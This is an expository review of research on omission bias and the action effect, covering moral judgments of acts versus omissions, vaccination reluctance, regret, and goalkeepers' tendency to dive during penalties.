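Two people would rather leave three men at risk than steer the train towards two. Preferring the more harmful omission was also uncommon in a medical problem, where an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage and the treatment had a 15% chance of causing it. The 48 participants considered the problem as a doctor, as a patient and as a public health official. They rated doing nothing above the safer treatment in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). With the risks reversed, they rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing in 3 of 144 (2%). So a few people would accept more harm to avoid acting, while many more judge a harmful act somewhat more severely than an equally harmful omission.

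People may also be responding to whether the outcome would have been the same without the person there, rather than whether the person acted. In one story, a soldier hopes to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. Of 27 participants, 14 thought it worse for him to stay where his body was blocking the aerial than to leave a badly pointed aerial alone. Both are omissions, but the message would have been lost with the badly pointed aerial even if he had not been there.

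### One ending per person

Spranca and colleagues showed every participant all the endings because people who saw only one might assume that a man who acts is more determined to do harm than a man who keeps quiet. But comparing cases can also change moral judgments. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found that people gave more weight to survival rates, and less to patients' suffering, when they judged two cancer treatments together than when they judged them one after the other.

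Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the experiment with a between-subjects design. Each of 313 Americans recruited online read one ending of the tennis story and then one ending of the witness story, and had to answer questions correctly to show that they had understood each. These are the average ratings, from 0 (not immoral) to 100 (as immoral as possible):

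| Story and result | Act | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Lendl falls ill and John wins | 78 | 64 |
| Lendl falls ill but wins anyway | 79 | 70 |
| Police fine the innocent driver | 80 | 73 |
| Police fine Lyle, who was at fault | 75 | 57 |

The asymmetry replicated, with an effect size for immorality of d = 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. The team also asked how much compensation the victim should receive, as a measure of responsibility, and found effects of 0.53 and 0.40. Participants still rated silence well above the middle of the scale in every version, so they condemned both the omission and the act strongly, and the act slightly more.

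The summary figures probably overstate the gap for the best-matched cases. In the witness story, the gap was 18 points when the police fined the right driver despite Ellen, but her silence harmed nobody in that ending. When the police fined the innocent driver, the gap was only 6 points (a d of about 0.28). In the tennis story, the effect was 0.60 when John talked Lendl out of a safe choice and 0.30 when he spoke before Lendl had chosen. Talking Lendl out of a choice he had already made is arguably more determined sabotage than anything in the silent version.

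Jamison and colleagues calculated that the original results were equivalent to effects of about 1.2 for the tennis story and 1.5 for the witness story. The original paper gave no averages, so they converted counts of people who rated one ending worse than another. Such counts come out high when people compare the endings directly, so these estimates don't mean that the asymmetry has shrunk by two thirds since 1991.

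The new design also allowed differences in perceived intention, which the old one had avoided. Participants thought the acts were more intentional than the omissions, by 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story. Some of the extra condemnation may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about what John and Ellen were trying to do.

The team also expected to find the action effect for regret, but participants thought that John and Ellen would regret their silence slightly more than their acts. The difference was 0.26 for Ellen and 0.18 for John, and John's could easily be due to chance. However, the question may have measured remorse, which is different from an investor's wish that selling shares had turned out better. People may expect less remorse from someone who poisons a rival than from someone who stays silent, because they consider the poisoner a worse offender.

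### The average across studies

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), very close to the effect in the replication. Effects were stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, as in the original experiments.

The data are good evidence that the average effect is above zero but poor evidence about its size, because the values that fit the data reasonably well range from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve and there is no asymmetry, 50% of people judging an act will rate it as worse than the average rating for the omission. An effect of 0.14 would raise that share to only 56%, a difference nobody would notice without a large study. An effect of 0.77 would raise it to 78%, which would be obvious in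 an ordinary classroom. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a researcher would need about 800 people in each group if it were 0.14 and fewer than 30 if it were 0.77.

Even this interval may be too narrow. An earlier version of the analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, used the same number of samples and articles but gave an estimate of 0.80. Yeung reported an interval of 0.52 to 1.09 for that estimate, which excludes the 0.45 that the team later published. The result evidently depends a great deal on which effects are included and how they are combined.

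The results also varied widely between studies. In the earlier version, about 94% of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some studies found almost no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Within-subjects designs tended to give larger effects than between-subjects ones, though not in every analysis. Yeung and colleagues had too few studies to determine which conditions strengthen the asymmetry.

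Tests for publication bias gave conflicting results, but the asymmetry remained after most of the corrections. The meta-analysis also had to leave out many older studies that did not report enough statistics.

The asymmetry appears across a wide range of offences. In DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated how wrong an act and an omission were for each offence. The researchers excluded anyone who saw nothing wrong with either. For causing an injury, the average rating was 20.0 for the act and 11.8 for the omission. For littering, the averages were 12.1 and 9.8. Ratings also differed clearly for cannibalism, cheating, flag-burning and euthanasia, but the difference for marijuana (4.9 and 3.3) was not statistically significant.

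Tahamata and Tseng (2025) were the first to report the asymmetry in a set of moral stories that other researchers had written to study intentions and outcomes. This finding is useful confirmation because the stories were not designed to produce the asymmetry. It also means that earlier studies using them may have mistaken some of the effect of acting or not acting for an effect of intention or outcome.

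The cross-cultural evidence is less direct. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes research on whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. People in 42 countries ranked three versions of the dilemma in the same order, but people in Eastern countries found the sacrifice less acceptable than people in Western ones. The Eastern participants may have been more reluctant to harm by acting, or may have given less weight to the number of lives saved. The dilemmas cannot separate these explanations because they do not pair a harmful act with an equally harmful omission.

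### Whether the acts and omissions break equal rules

Almost everyone accepts a strict rule against tricking people into eating something that will make them ill. The expectation that a tennis player will warn a rival about the salad is weaker and vaguer. If people condemn John less for staying silent, they may be responding to the weaker rule he broke rather than to his inaction.

Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that earlier experiments did not control for whether the act and the omission broke equivalent rules. A fair test could compare a nurse who gives a drug that the patient's chart forbids with one who withholds a drug that the chart requires. The asymmetry disappeared when they made the rules equivalent, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm. They conclude that it is not a basic moral disposition and arises only in complex moral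 situations.

Some of the older evidence fits their account. One of Spranca and colleagues' students excused Ellen's silence by saying that keeping one's mouth shut seems to be the norm these days. In the earlier version of their meta-analysis, Yeung and colleagues found some sign that the asymmetry was stronger when the person had no clear responsibility for the victim, although another of their analyses did not show this. The published average of 0.45 does not answer Willemsen and Reuter, because pooling experiments in which different rules apply to the act and the omission does not remove that difference.

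A more serious difficulty is that it may be impossible to match the rules. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, make this objection to a different set of experiments, which also swapped acts and omissions while trying to keep the moral norms the same. They found that participants often did not accept the researchers' assumptions about which outcome was worse or which behaviour the norm required, and they consider this problem almost inherent in the method. If participants think the nurse's duty to give the drug matters more than the ban on giving it, that difference could cancel out a real asymmetry between acts and omissions. The same doubt applies to the tennis story, where unequal rules could have created an asymmetry.

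If Willemsen and Reuter are right, people's judgments of John may be consistent, since they condemn him according to the rule he broke. Their account would still leave open why rules against harmful acts are so often stricter than rules against harmful omissions, and whether they should be.

### Punishing with real money

*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment norms* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2021) tested the role of rules in another way, by letting people pay to punish each other in economic games. The games involved 580 people. In the main study, 210 of them played repeatedly in groups of five, with new roles each round. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of game money, which cost a victim 120. Two others could each press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40 units, which they split if both pressed. If someone pressed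 red and nobody pressed green, the victim's loss resulted from one act and two omissions. A bystander could then propose fines for any of these three players. The victim had to approve the proposal and shared the cost with the bystander, which was one unit for every three units of fines.

In another version, two players had to press red for the harm to occur and only one could press green. This made punishing the omission cheaper, since there was one omitter to fine and two actors. If people punish acts because it is usually more efficient, they should have switched to fining omissions, but most did not. In the version with one act, 27 of 35 groups proposed higher fines for acts on average, as did 32 of 37 in the version with two. Players spent slightly less to punish people who shared responsibility with someone else, but this effect was about half as large as the preference for punishing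 acts.

Of the 110 players who ever proposed a fine, 86 (78%) proposed fining an omitter at least once. When the victim approved a fine, the group usually punished both acts and omissions. In each version, groups punished both in just over a fifth of the harmful rounds, only acts in 7% or 8%, and only omissions in 2% or 3%. They punished nobody in the remaining two thirds.

Players as a whole treated acts and omissions differently in both versions of the game, but those who thought it equally fair to punish both came close to treating them alike. Afterwards, 51% of players said it was fairer to punish pressing red, 30% thought the two equally fair to punish, and 19% said it was fairer to punish not pressing green. According to the study's statistical model, a player who saw no difference in fairness spent only 0.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 2.6 units for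 a player who saw the greatest possible difference. This supports the view that the asymmetry depends on what rules people think apply. However, players answered the fairness question after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

A follow-up with 138 people required two acts and two omissions for the harm to occur, so both cost the same to punish. All 23 groups proposed higher fines for acts, averaging 4.2 units, compared with 1.2 for omissions. But the acts and omissions still differed in another way. Players who pressed red took money at someone else's expense, while those who did not press green declined to pay for damage that others had started. Many people would judge theft more harshly than a refusal to compensate its victim, whatever they thought about acts and omissions in general.

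## Vaccination choices and the dispute over omission bias

The stories about John and Ellen test how people judge someone who harms another person. Vaccination raises the question of whether people will accept more deaths to avoid causing any themselves.

The flu problem described at the start, in which flu kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children, comes from Ritov and Baron's 1990 paper *Reluctance to Vaccinate*. Participants considered vaccine risks between 0 and 10 deaths per 10,000 and gave the highest risk at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any risk below 10 deaths per 10,000.

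Most participants gave an answer well below 9. The average limit of about 5 covers only the reluctant participants, some of whom would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 refuses a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000, even though the flu kills 10, so refusing leads to 4 extra deaths per 10,000. If the parents of a million children all did this, 1,000 children would die of flu instead of 600 from the vaccine. A parent with a limit of zero refuses even a vaccine that kills 1 child in 10,000, which leads to 9 extra deaths per 10,000.

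A limit of 5 implies that one death from the vaccine counts as much as two from flu. Loss aversion could produce this ratio if people treat vaccine deaths as losses and prevented flu deaths as gains. But as Baron and Ritov point out, loss aversion can't explain a limit of zero unless people give the prevented deaths no weight.

When Ritov and Baron changed the story so that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway, reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to come from the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived. In another version, the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children, and parents could not get a test that would show whether their child belonged to it. Parents became more reluctant, even though the overall risk was the same and they could not use what they had been told about the group.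 People apparently dislike a risk more when they know that an important fact about it is missing, and this dislike is separate from any dislike of acting.

### Parents and the whooping cough vaccine

Answers about an imaginary vaccine matter more if they are related to what parents do. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for such a link with the whooping cough vaccine of the time, which Baron and Ritov said could kill or permanently injure a few children. They mailed a questionnaire to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. It asked what they believed about the vaccine and the disease and whether they had vaccinated their children or planned to, and it included problems designed to detect omission bias.

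Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine or intended to. They were more likely than the others to think that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which would be reason enough to refuse. They were also more likely to show omission bias in the test problems, even after the researchers adjusted for their stated beliefs about the danger (p = 0.004).

This correlation is evidence that the test problems measure something related to real decisions, but it doesn't show that omission bias caused anyone to refuse. Parents who had already refused for some other reason may have given answers that fitted their decision. Distrust of doctors could also have led to both the refusals and the cautious answers. Allowing for stated beliefs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a questionnaire answer is a crude measure of how dangerous someone thinks a vaccine is.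 The survey also can't show how common omission bias is, since readers of a magazine that debated the vaccine are unlikely to be typical parents, and nearly half of them did not reply.

Two later studies found similar links. *Cognitive processes and the decisions of some parents to forego pertussis vaccination* (Meszaros et al., 1996) used questionnaires from 294 parents. A preference for errors of omission again helped predict their decisions. So did the perceived dangers of the vaccine, doubts about the information, and the knowledge that other children's vaccinations protect an unvaccinated child.

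*Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which DiBonaventura and Chapman compared adults' answers about an imaginary vaccine with whether they got a free flu vaccine. The adults imagined a 10% chance of catching a disease and a vaccine that might cause the same disease. Many rejected the vaccine even when its risk was 9% or less, and those who were more reluctant were less likely to get the real flu vaccine. They can't have refused the imaginary vaccine because its side effects seemed worse than the disease, since it could cause only the disease it prevented.

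### Connolly and Reb's objections

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that researchers had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. Some of their objections concern measurement. The response scale in the flu problem stopped at 10, so nobody could accept a vaccine risk of 12 to avoid a flu risk of 10. Careless or confused answers could therefore look like omission bias but never like its opposite.

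The task is also hard because participants must balance two small probabilities to find the exact risk at which they would stop vaccinating. A real parent only has to decide whether to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb considered a simple yes-or-no choice more accurate.

Baron and Ritov's reply, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reported new data that showed omission bias with methods they considered appropriate. If those methods were sound, the earlier questionnaires did not create the bias, although they may have exaggerated it. Numerical tasks might even reduce it. When Lemli and Landy had people judge medical treatments, those who had to give a number that made two treatments equal relied mostly on how well the treatments worked, while those who chose between treatments or rated them paid more attention to patients' suffering. If vaccine problems work the same way,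 asking people for the maximum risk they would accept should draw their attention to the death rates and make them less reluctant to vaccinate. But Lemli and Landy compared effectiveness with suffering, not acts with omissions.

Participants who accept no vaccine risk are difficult to classify. According to the criticism summarised by Jamison and colleagues, some people may hold such rigid beliefs about life and death that they never consider an option with any risk of killing a child. An average limit of about 5 could mean that most reluctant parents would accept half the risk of the flu, or that half of them would accept no risk and the other half almost as much as the flu. Baron and Ritov had suggested in 1994 that people with a limit of zero compare the vaccine with a healthy child and give no weight to the flu. That would be an extreme form of omission bias, whereas the critics see a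 rule against taking any such risk. Because a limit of zero fits both explanations, the objection still stands.

The strongest evidence against a general omission bias comes from Connolly and Reb's own experiment. They described a vaccine whose side effects were as severe and as likely as the flu it prevented, and asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate. If most people prefer harm from inaction to equal harm from action, most should have refused, but a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. According to a report from the National Academies Press, Meszaros and colleagues found that 95% of parents who vaccinated their children said they would still do so if every other child had been vaccinated and their own could not catch the disease. These parents would accept the risks of a vaccine for no medical benefit, perhaps because they assumed that the majority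 must be right.

Baron and Ritov accepted that some people prefer to act, but argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority have it. This seems right for vaccination, because a contagious disease can keep spreading through a minority of unprotected children. But it is a weaker claim than that people in general prefer harmful omissions. The experiments also differ in their stakes. Ritov and Baron asked about a child's death. In the version of the equal-risk story that Reb and Connolly (2007) adapted for *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, the worst outcome was nearly three weeks of illness. People may be more willing to risk causing an illness than a death.

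Critics have also objected that some differences between acts and omissions disappear when each participant sees only one version of a story. This objection matters less for vaccination than for judgments of John, because a parent deciding about a vaccine compares acting with not acting.

Connolly and Reb had a further reason to doubt that "omission" was the right word, since few of their participants mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. This is weak evidence by itself because people don't always know why they choose as they do, but Baron and Ritov's new data partly supported their doubt. The bias seemed to depend mostly on whether a person causes harm directly, not on whether they act. Injecting a vaccine that kills a child causes the death directly, while leaving the child exposed to a virus causes it indirectly at most.

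Connolly and Reb (2012) argue in *Towards Interactive, Internet-based Decision Aid for Vaccination Decisions* that nobody has established what an unbiased vaccination decision would be. This is clearly true of their equal-risk story, where neither choice is a mistake. It is less convincing for the original flu problem, where a parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 makes their own child considerably more likely to die. Anyone defending that refusal has to appeal to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

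### Distrust, doubt and regret

The experiments tell participants what the risks are. Outside the laboratory, many people who refuse a vaccine don't believe the official figures. Suppose doctors say that a vaccine kills 1 child in a million and that the disease kills 10. A parent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the doctors are wrong and the vaccine really kills 100. The number of vaccine deaths the parent expects per million children is:

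(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 100) = 20.8

This is more than twice the number of deaths from the disease, so refusing is the safer choice by the parent's own estimate. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the refusal involves no omission bias.

Much of the evidence on COVID-19 vaccines points to distrust as a reason for refusal. Boston University's *Big Majority of Young Adults Are Pro-COVID Vaccine* describes a national American study in which most young adults supported vaccination, and opponents were more likely to distrust science and government. VaccineNation's *Deliberate ignorance predicted vaccine refusal in study* describes research that tracked which facts about COVID-19 vaccines people chose to look at, and found that ignoring some of the evidence predicted refusal. Omission bias would mean choosing the larger risk to avoid acting, which people can hardly do if they have not looked at the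 risks.

A parent can also get an alarming figure from an official source. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) describes an internal memo at the FDA, the American drug regulator, that attributed the deaths of at least 10 children to COVID-19 vaccines. The memo relied on a database that accepts reports of suspected side effects from anyone and cannot establish their cause. Twelve former heads of the agency criticised the memo's claims, but a parent who heard only about the memo would have had a reason to refuse vaccination that had nothing to do with acts and omissions.

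Even people who trust the authorities may prefer a risk they understand to one they don't. *Mapping the Cognitive Biases Related to Vaccination*, a review, calls this ambiguity aversion and distinguishes it from omission bias. The missing test in Ritov and Baron's story may have had a similar effect. *Corrigendum* (Simonovic, Gesser-Edelsburg and Taber, 2025) restates the findings of a study of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the United States and Israel. The unvaccinated reported more ambiguity, anger and resistance to pressure. They also thought they were less likely to catch the disease and expected it to be less severe.

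Omission bias can overlap with other reasons for not vaccinating, such as distrust. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias trusted medical providers less and gave vaccination a lower priority. Distrust might make parents reluctant to act, or parents who are already reluctant might come to distrust doctors who urge them to vaccinate. For COVID-19 vaccines, researchers at USC Dornsife observed that people are often more cautious when deciding for their children than for themselves, and that some would rather do nothing than vaccinate a child. This could be omission bias, but it could equally reflect a belief that healthy children had little to gain from the vaccine.

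If omission bias influences these decisions, it probably doesn't do so by distorting how people see or remember the harm. In *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, Jiménez and colleagues (2020) tested 202 women and found no effect of omission bias on how severe they thought the harm was or on what they remembered.

Connolly and Reb suggest that some parents, overwhelmed by information, base their decision on a single reason. A parent might think only of how terrible it would feel if the vaccine harmed the child, and ignore the harm from the disease and how likely either harm is. They think this may help explain why British uptake of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell after a 1998 paper, since discredited, linked it to serious side effects. A parent who thought only about measles would choose to vaccinate, but that reasoning would be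 equally incomplete.

Reb and Connolly's own account centres on regret. In their 2003 experiments, participants' intentions depended mainly on how much regret they expected if vaccinating or not vaccinating turned out badly, which led some to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it. They also cite Wroe, Turner and Salkovskis (2004), who studied real immunisation decisions and found that expected regret was the strongest predictor of how likely parents were to immunise their child. It accounted for 57% of the variation, compared with 1% for demographic differences.

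Wroe and colleagues, however, treated expected regret as part of omission bias, so each side can cite their result as support. The disagreement is partly about how to define omission bias. Regret produces the bias when a parent refuses a vaccine because they would regret a death from it more than a death from flu, but it gives them no reason to prefer the omission if they would regret both deaths equally.

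Anticipated regret over doing nothing can also encourage people to vaccinate. Respiratory Therapy's *Regret may influence flu vaccination rates* describes an experiment by Baldwin and colleagues with 263 college students. Students who wrote about why they might regret not getting a flu vaccine became more motivated to get one, but those who only rated their expected regret on a scale did not. Some people who skip the vaccine may not have thought about how they would feel if they fell ill or infected someone close to them.

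## Regret and the cases where people prefer to act

Expected regret can discourage people from acting only if they think action brings more regret than inaction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this in 1982 with a story about two investors. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then find out that they would be $1,200 better off with shares in B. A large majority of participants said George felt more regret.

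Paul and George end up with the same shares and have missed out on the same sum, and differ only in how they got there. This is the action effect, the oldest finding in research on action and inaction.

### Norm theory

In 1986, Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed an explanation called norm theory. People react more strongly to a bad outcome when they can easily imagine it not happening, and this is easier when its cause was unusual. George only has to picture himself leaving his shares alone, whereas Paul has to picture doing something he never did. Feldman and colleagues give another of Kahneman and Miller's examples, in which two people have accidents while driving home from work, one on the usual road and the other on a new road taken for a change of scenery. Most people expect the second driver to feel worse. Both drivers acted, so how unusual a choice is seems to matter separately from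 whether it involves acting.

If actions stand out, they should intensify pleasure as well as regret. Baron and Ritov tested this with 62 Israeli students. In one story, two investors each made 6,000 shekels but would have made 10,000 with the other company's shares. Forty-two students thought the investor who had kept the same shares would feel better, and 19 chose the one who had switched. The results were almost identical when both investors lost money, so the difference came from missing a better result, not from ending up poorer. When the investors got the better of the two possible results, slightly more than half of the students thought the one who had switched would feel happier, but this could easily be due to chance. The evidence that action intensifies regret is therefore stronger than the evidence that it intensifies pleasure.

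Feldman and colleagues cite several successful replications of the action effect, but its average size is less certain. Yeung and Feldman (2022) planned a meta-analysis in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Emotions and Counterfactual Thoughts* and had the method approved before they had results. They were still asking other researchers for data in 2024, according to *Meta-analysis on action-effect*, a notice from the European Association of Social Psychology.

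George's choice also combines acting with giving up the status quo. The 1992 experiments in *Status-quo and omission biases*, described earlier, separated the two. Participants reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed an action, whether the action had changed the existing state or preserved it. They still preferred inaction when both options led to something new.

Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why doing nothing should be the normal choice. In some situations it clearly isn't, and norm theory predicts that people in those situations will regret inaction more than action.

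### Coaches who change nothing

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested this prediction with Dutch students and a story about two football coaches. Both teams have just lost 4–0. For the next match, Steenland brings in three new players and Straathof keeps the same team. Both lose again, 3–0. Other students read that the teams had won their previous match, or read nothing about it. Three of the experiments used this design, and together they gave these results:

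| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

A defeat gives a coach a reason to change something, so keeping the same team becomes the unusual choice. In another experiment, the teams had earlier lost to either professionals or other amateurs. An amateur team learns little about itself by losing to professionals, and in that version the students split almost evenly over which coach would feel more regret. When the teams had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students chose the coach who had changed nothing. This suggests that people expect regret, fairly sensibly, when someone ignores a good reason to act.

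Zeelenberg and colleagues attribute the reversal to responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the passive coach's responsibility for the second defeat at 5.2 and the active coach's at 3.2. After an earlier win, the ratings were 2.9 for the passive coach and 4.6 for the active one. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, the earlier result no longer helped predict expected regret. But responsibility does not seem to explain the ordinary action effect. When the story left out the previous match, students held both coaches equally responsible (4.0 each) and still expected somewhat more regret from the one who had acted. Only 25 students read that version, so this evidence is weak.

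### Regrets over a lifetime

Long-term regret may also be a reason to act. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported in 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short term, but regret what they failed to do more when they look back over their lives. If so, someone who avoids acting for fear of short-term regret may later regret not having acted.

Kahneman replied that these were different kinds of regret. Hot regret is the immediate reaction to a bad outcome, while wistful regret is a milder sadness about what might have been. According to Zeelenberg and colleagues, Gilovich and Medvec later agreed that both exist. Lifetime regrets are also harder to compare than those of Paul and George, who know exactly how much they would have earned from the other choice. Someone who never went to university can imagine that going would have turned out as well as they like.

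Yeung and Feldman (2022) repeated four of the original studies in *Revisiting the Temporal Pattern of Regret in Action Versus Inaction*. The news site Silicon Canals reports that they recruited 988 Americans and that three of the studies again supported the pattern, but with weaker effects. In the fourth, which asked people about their own recent and lifetime regrets, the balance between actions and inactions barely changed with time. Silicon Canals adds that an 84-to-16 split in the original work came from only 32 people. The change over time is therefore less certain than the action effect, especially for regrets about people's own lives.

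### Goalkeepers who dive

Goalkeepers have a job in which action is normal. A penalty takes about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the keeper usually has to choose a side, or stay in the middle, at about the moment of the kick. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, studied 286 penalties from top leagues and championships, leaving out shots that missed the goal:

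| Keeper's choice | Share of penalties | Penalties saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 49.3% | 20 of 141 (14.2%) |
| Stay central | 6.3% | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
| Dive right | 44.4% | 16 of 127 (12.6%) |

Keepers hardly ever stayed central, the choice with the highest success rate. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that a keeper who dives the wrong way can feel unlucky, while one who stands still and concedes seems not to have tried. They also surveyed 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, 25 of whom considered diving more normal than staying central. The evidence about regret was weaker, since 17 keepers said they would feel equally bad about conceding whatever they had done. Among the rest, 11 would feel worse if they had stayed central and 4 if they had dived.

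The 33% success rate probably exaggerates the benefit of staying central. It comes from 18 penalties, and three fewer saves would have cut it to 17%. In 10 of those 18 the kicker also shot down the middle, compared with 27% of the penalties where the keeper dived. Some keepers may have stayed because they could tell where the shot was going. A keeper who always stayed central would not have that advantage. Keepers who stayed saved 60% of central shots and none to the sides, and 28.7% of all shots were central, so this keeper could expect to save:

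0.60 × 28.7% ≈ 17%

The same calculation gives about 12% for always diving left and 11% for always diving right. Staying central still looks better, but by about 5 or 6 percentage points instead of 20, and the 60% comes from only ten shots.

Kickers would also notice a keeper who always stayed central and aim for the corners, as Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge. Game theorists deal with this by looking for a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other unable to do better by changing strategy. Azar and Bar-Eli (2010), in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, calculated one from the same 286 penalties. Let p be the probability that the keeper dives left and q the probability that the keeper stays central. The kicker's chances of scoring are then:

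- Shooting to the keeper's left: 0.704p + q + (1 − p − q)
- Shooting down the middle: 0.902p + 0.4q + 0.968(1 − p − q)
- Shooting to the keeper's right: p + q + 0.746(1 − p − q)

The decimals are the shares of shots that kickers scored for each combination of choices. In equilibrium the three chances are equal, which requires p = 0.411 and q = 0.110. Keepers should therefore stay central for 11.0% of penalties, but they did so for 6.3%. By a matching calculation, kickers should shoot down the middle 20.3% of the time, but they did so 28.7% of the time. The equilibrium still predicted the players' choices better than any alternative Azar and Bar-Eli tried, such as choosing each direction equally often. Azar and Bar-Eli suggest that the bias towards action may be small.

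*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) rejects the claim of bias altogether. It argues that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated a contest between two players as if only one were making a decision. After adding 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, it finds that keepers are very close to their best strategy on average. It describes the habit of diving as a useful rule of thumb.

The kickers' results also suggest that keepers are not making a large mistake. If keepers left the middle badly unguarded, kickers would score much more often by shooting there. In the original data, keepers saved 13% of central shots and 15% of shots to the sides, so kickers gained very little by shooting down the middle. Avugos, Azar and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in soccer penalty shootouts*, analysed 546 penalties from men's shootouts and found that central shots scored less often than shots to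 the sides (67.7% against 75.5%), although this difference could be due to chance. At most, keepers seem to be missing a chance to save more shots from kickers who shoot down the middle too often.

These comparisons depend on how wide the "middle" is. Avugos and colleagues note that researchers judging by eye classed 9% of shots in one sample as central, while measurement with a centre 240 cm wide gave 23.8% in another. Averages can also hide differences between players. *Stop Guessing* (2025), a study of goalkeepers' penalty strategies, finds that the best policy depends on what the goalkeeper can do. So there is good evidence that keepers regard diving as normal, but not that it leads them to concede many more goals.

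### Missed offers

Inaction can also become normal through repetition, as in inaction inertia, where people turn down a decent offer after missing a better one. This may be because the second offer looks poor beside the first, or because accepting it would remind people of what they missed. Refusing may be reasonable, since a seller who once made a better offer might do so again.

In *Inaction Inertia Effect*, Sardinha Borborema, de Moraes Ferreira and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with 436 Brazilians. Participants read stories about a hotel, a car, a frequent-flyer scheme and a fitness centre. In each story they had missed a much better offer, a slightly better one or none, and they rated how likely they were to accept the offer now available. Six of the 12 comparisons between these conditions gave the same result as the original study.

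In three of the four stories, people who had missed a much better offer were less willing to accept than those who had missed a slightly better one. But they were less willing than people who had missed nothing only in the car story, and in the fitness-centre story they were more willing. A new story about a streaming service showed the expected difference. FORRT's *Inaction inertia*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this replication as successful and an earlier one as mixed. "Mixed" seems to describe both better. If missing an offer makes people passive, they should be less willing to accept than people who never had the earlier offer, and mostly they weren't.

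### What counts as normal

These studies suggest that people favour whatever is normal for the role and situation. For a shareholder with no particular reason to sell, that means doing nothing. For a coach after a bad defeat, it means changing the team, and for a goalkeeper, it means diving. Most of the early experiments put people in the shareholder's position, which may be why the results so often showed a preference for inaction.

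Feldman and colleagues use normality to connect the whole field. They say it can come from what a person has done before, what the situation calls for or what other people do, and they report that each has its own effect on regret. They also cite surveys in which people generally view action more favourably than inaction, and suggest that the possibility of harm reverses this preference. Normality doesn't explain why people expected John and Ellen to regret their harmful silence slightly more than a harmful act. The reason may be that both of them wanted the harm to happen.

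The account also risks being circular. If researchers call an option normal because people regret it less, normality can't explain the regret. They need to establish what is normal separately, as Bar-Eli and colleagues did by asking goalkeepers, or vary it, as Zeelenberg and colleagues did by varying the result of the previous match.

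## Why harmful acts are judged more harshly

Expected regret can help explain why people avoid acting themselves, but it is a poor explanation of why they condemn other people's harmful acts. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) points out that this explanation would require onlookers to condemn John because of the regret they expect him to feel. In any case, people expected him to regret his silence slightly more than his recommendation. Other explanations concern what the act causes, what it reveals about John and which rules it breaks.

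### Acts seem to cause more

Many of the students who excused John's silence said it did less to cause the illness. But disapproval can also change people's views about causes. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, describe an earlier study in which a speeding driver crashes on a slippery road. People thought he did more to cause the crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Perhaps people see John's recommendation as more of a cause only because they already think it is worse.

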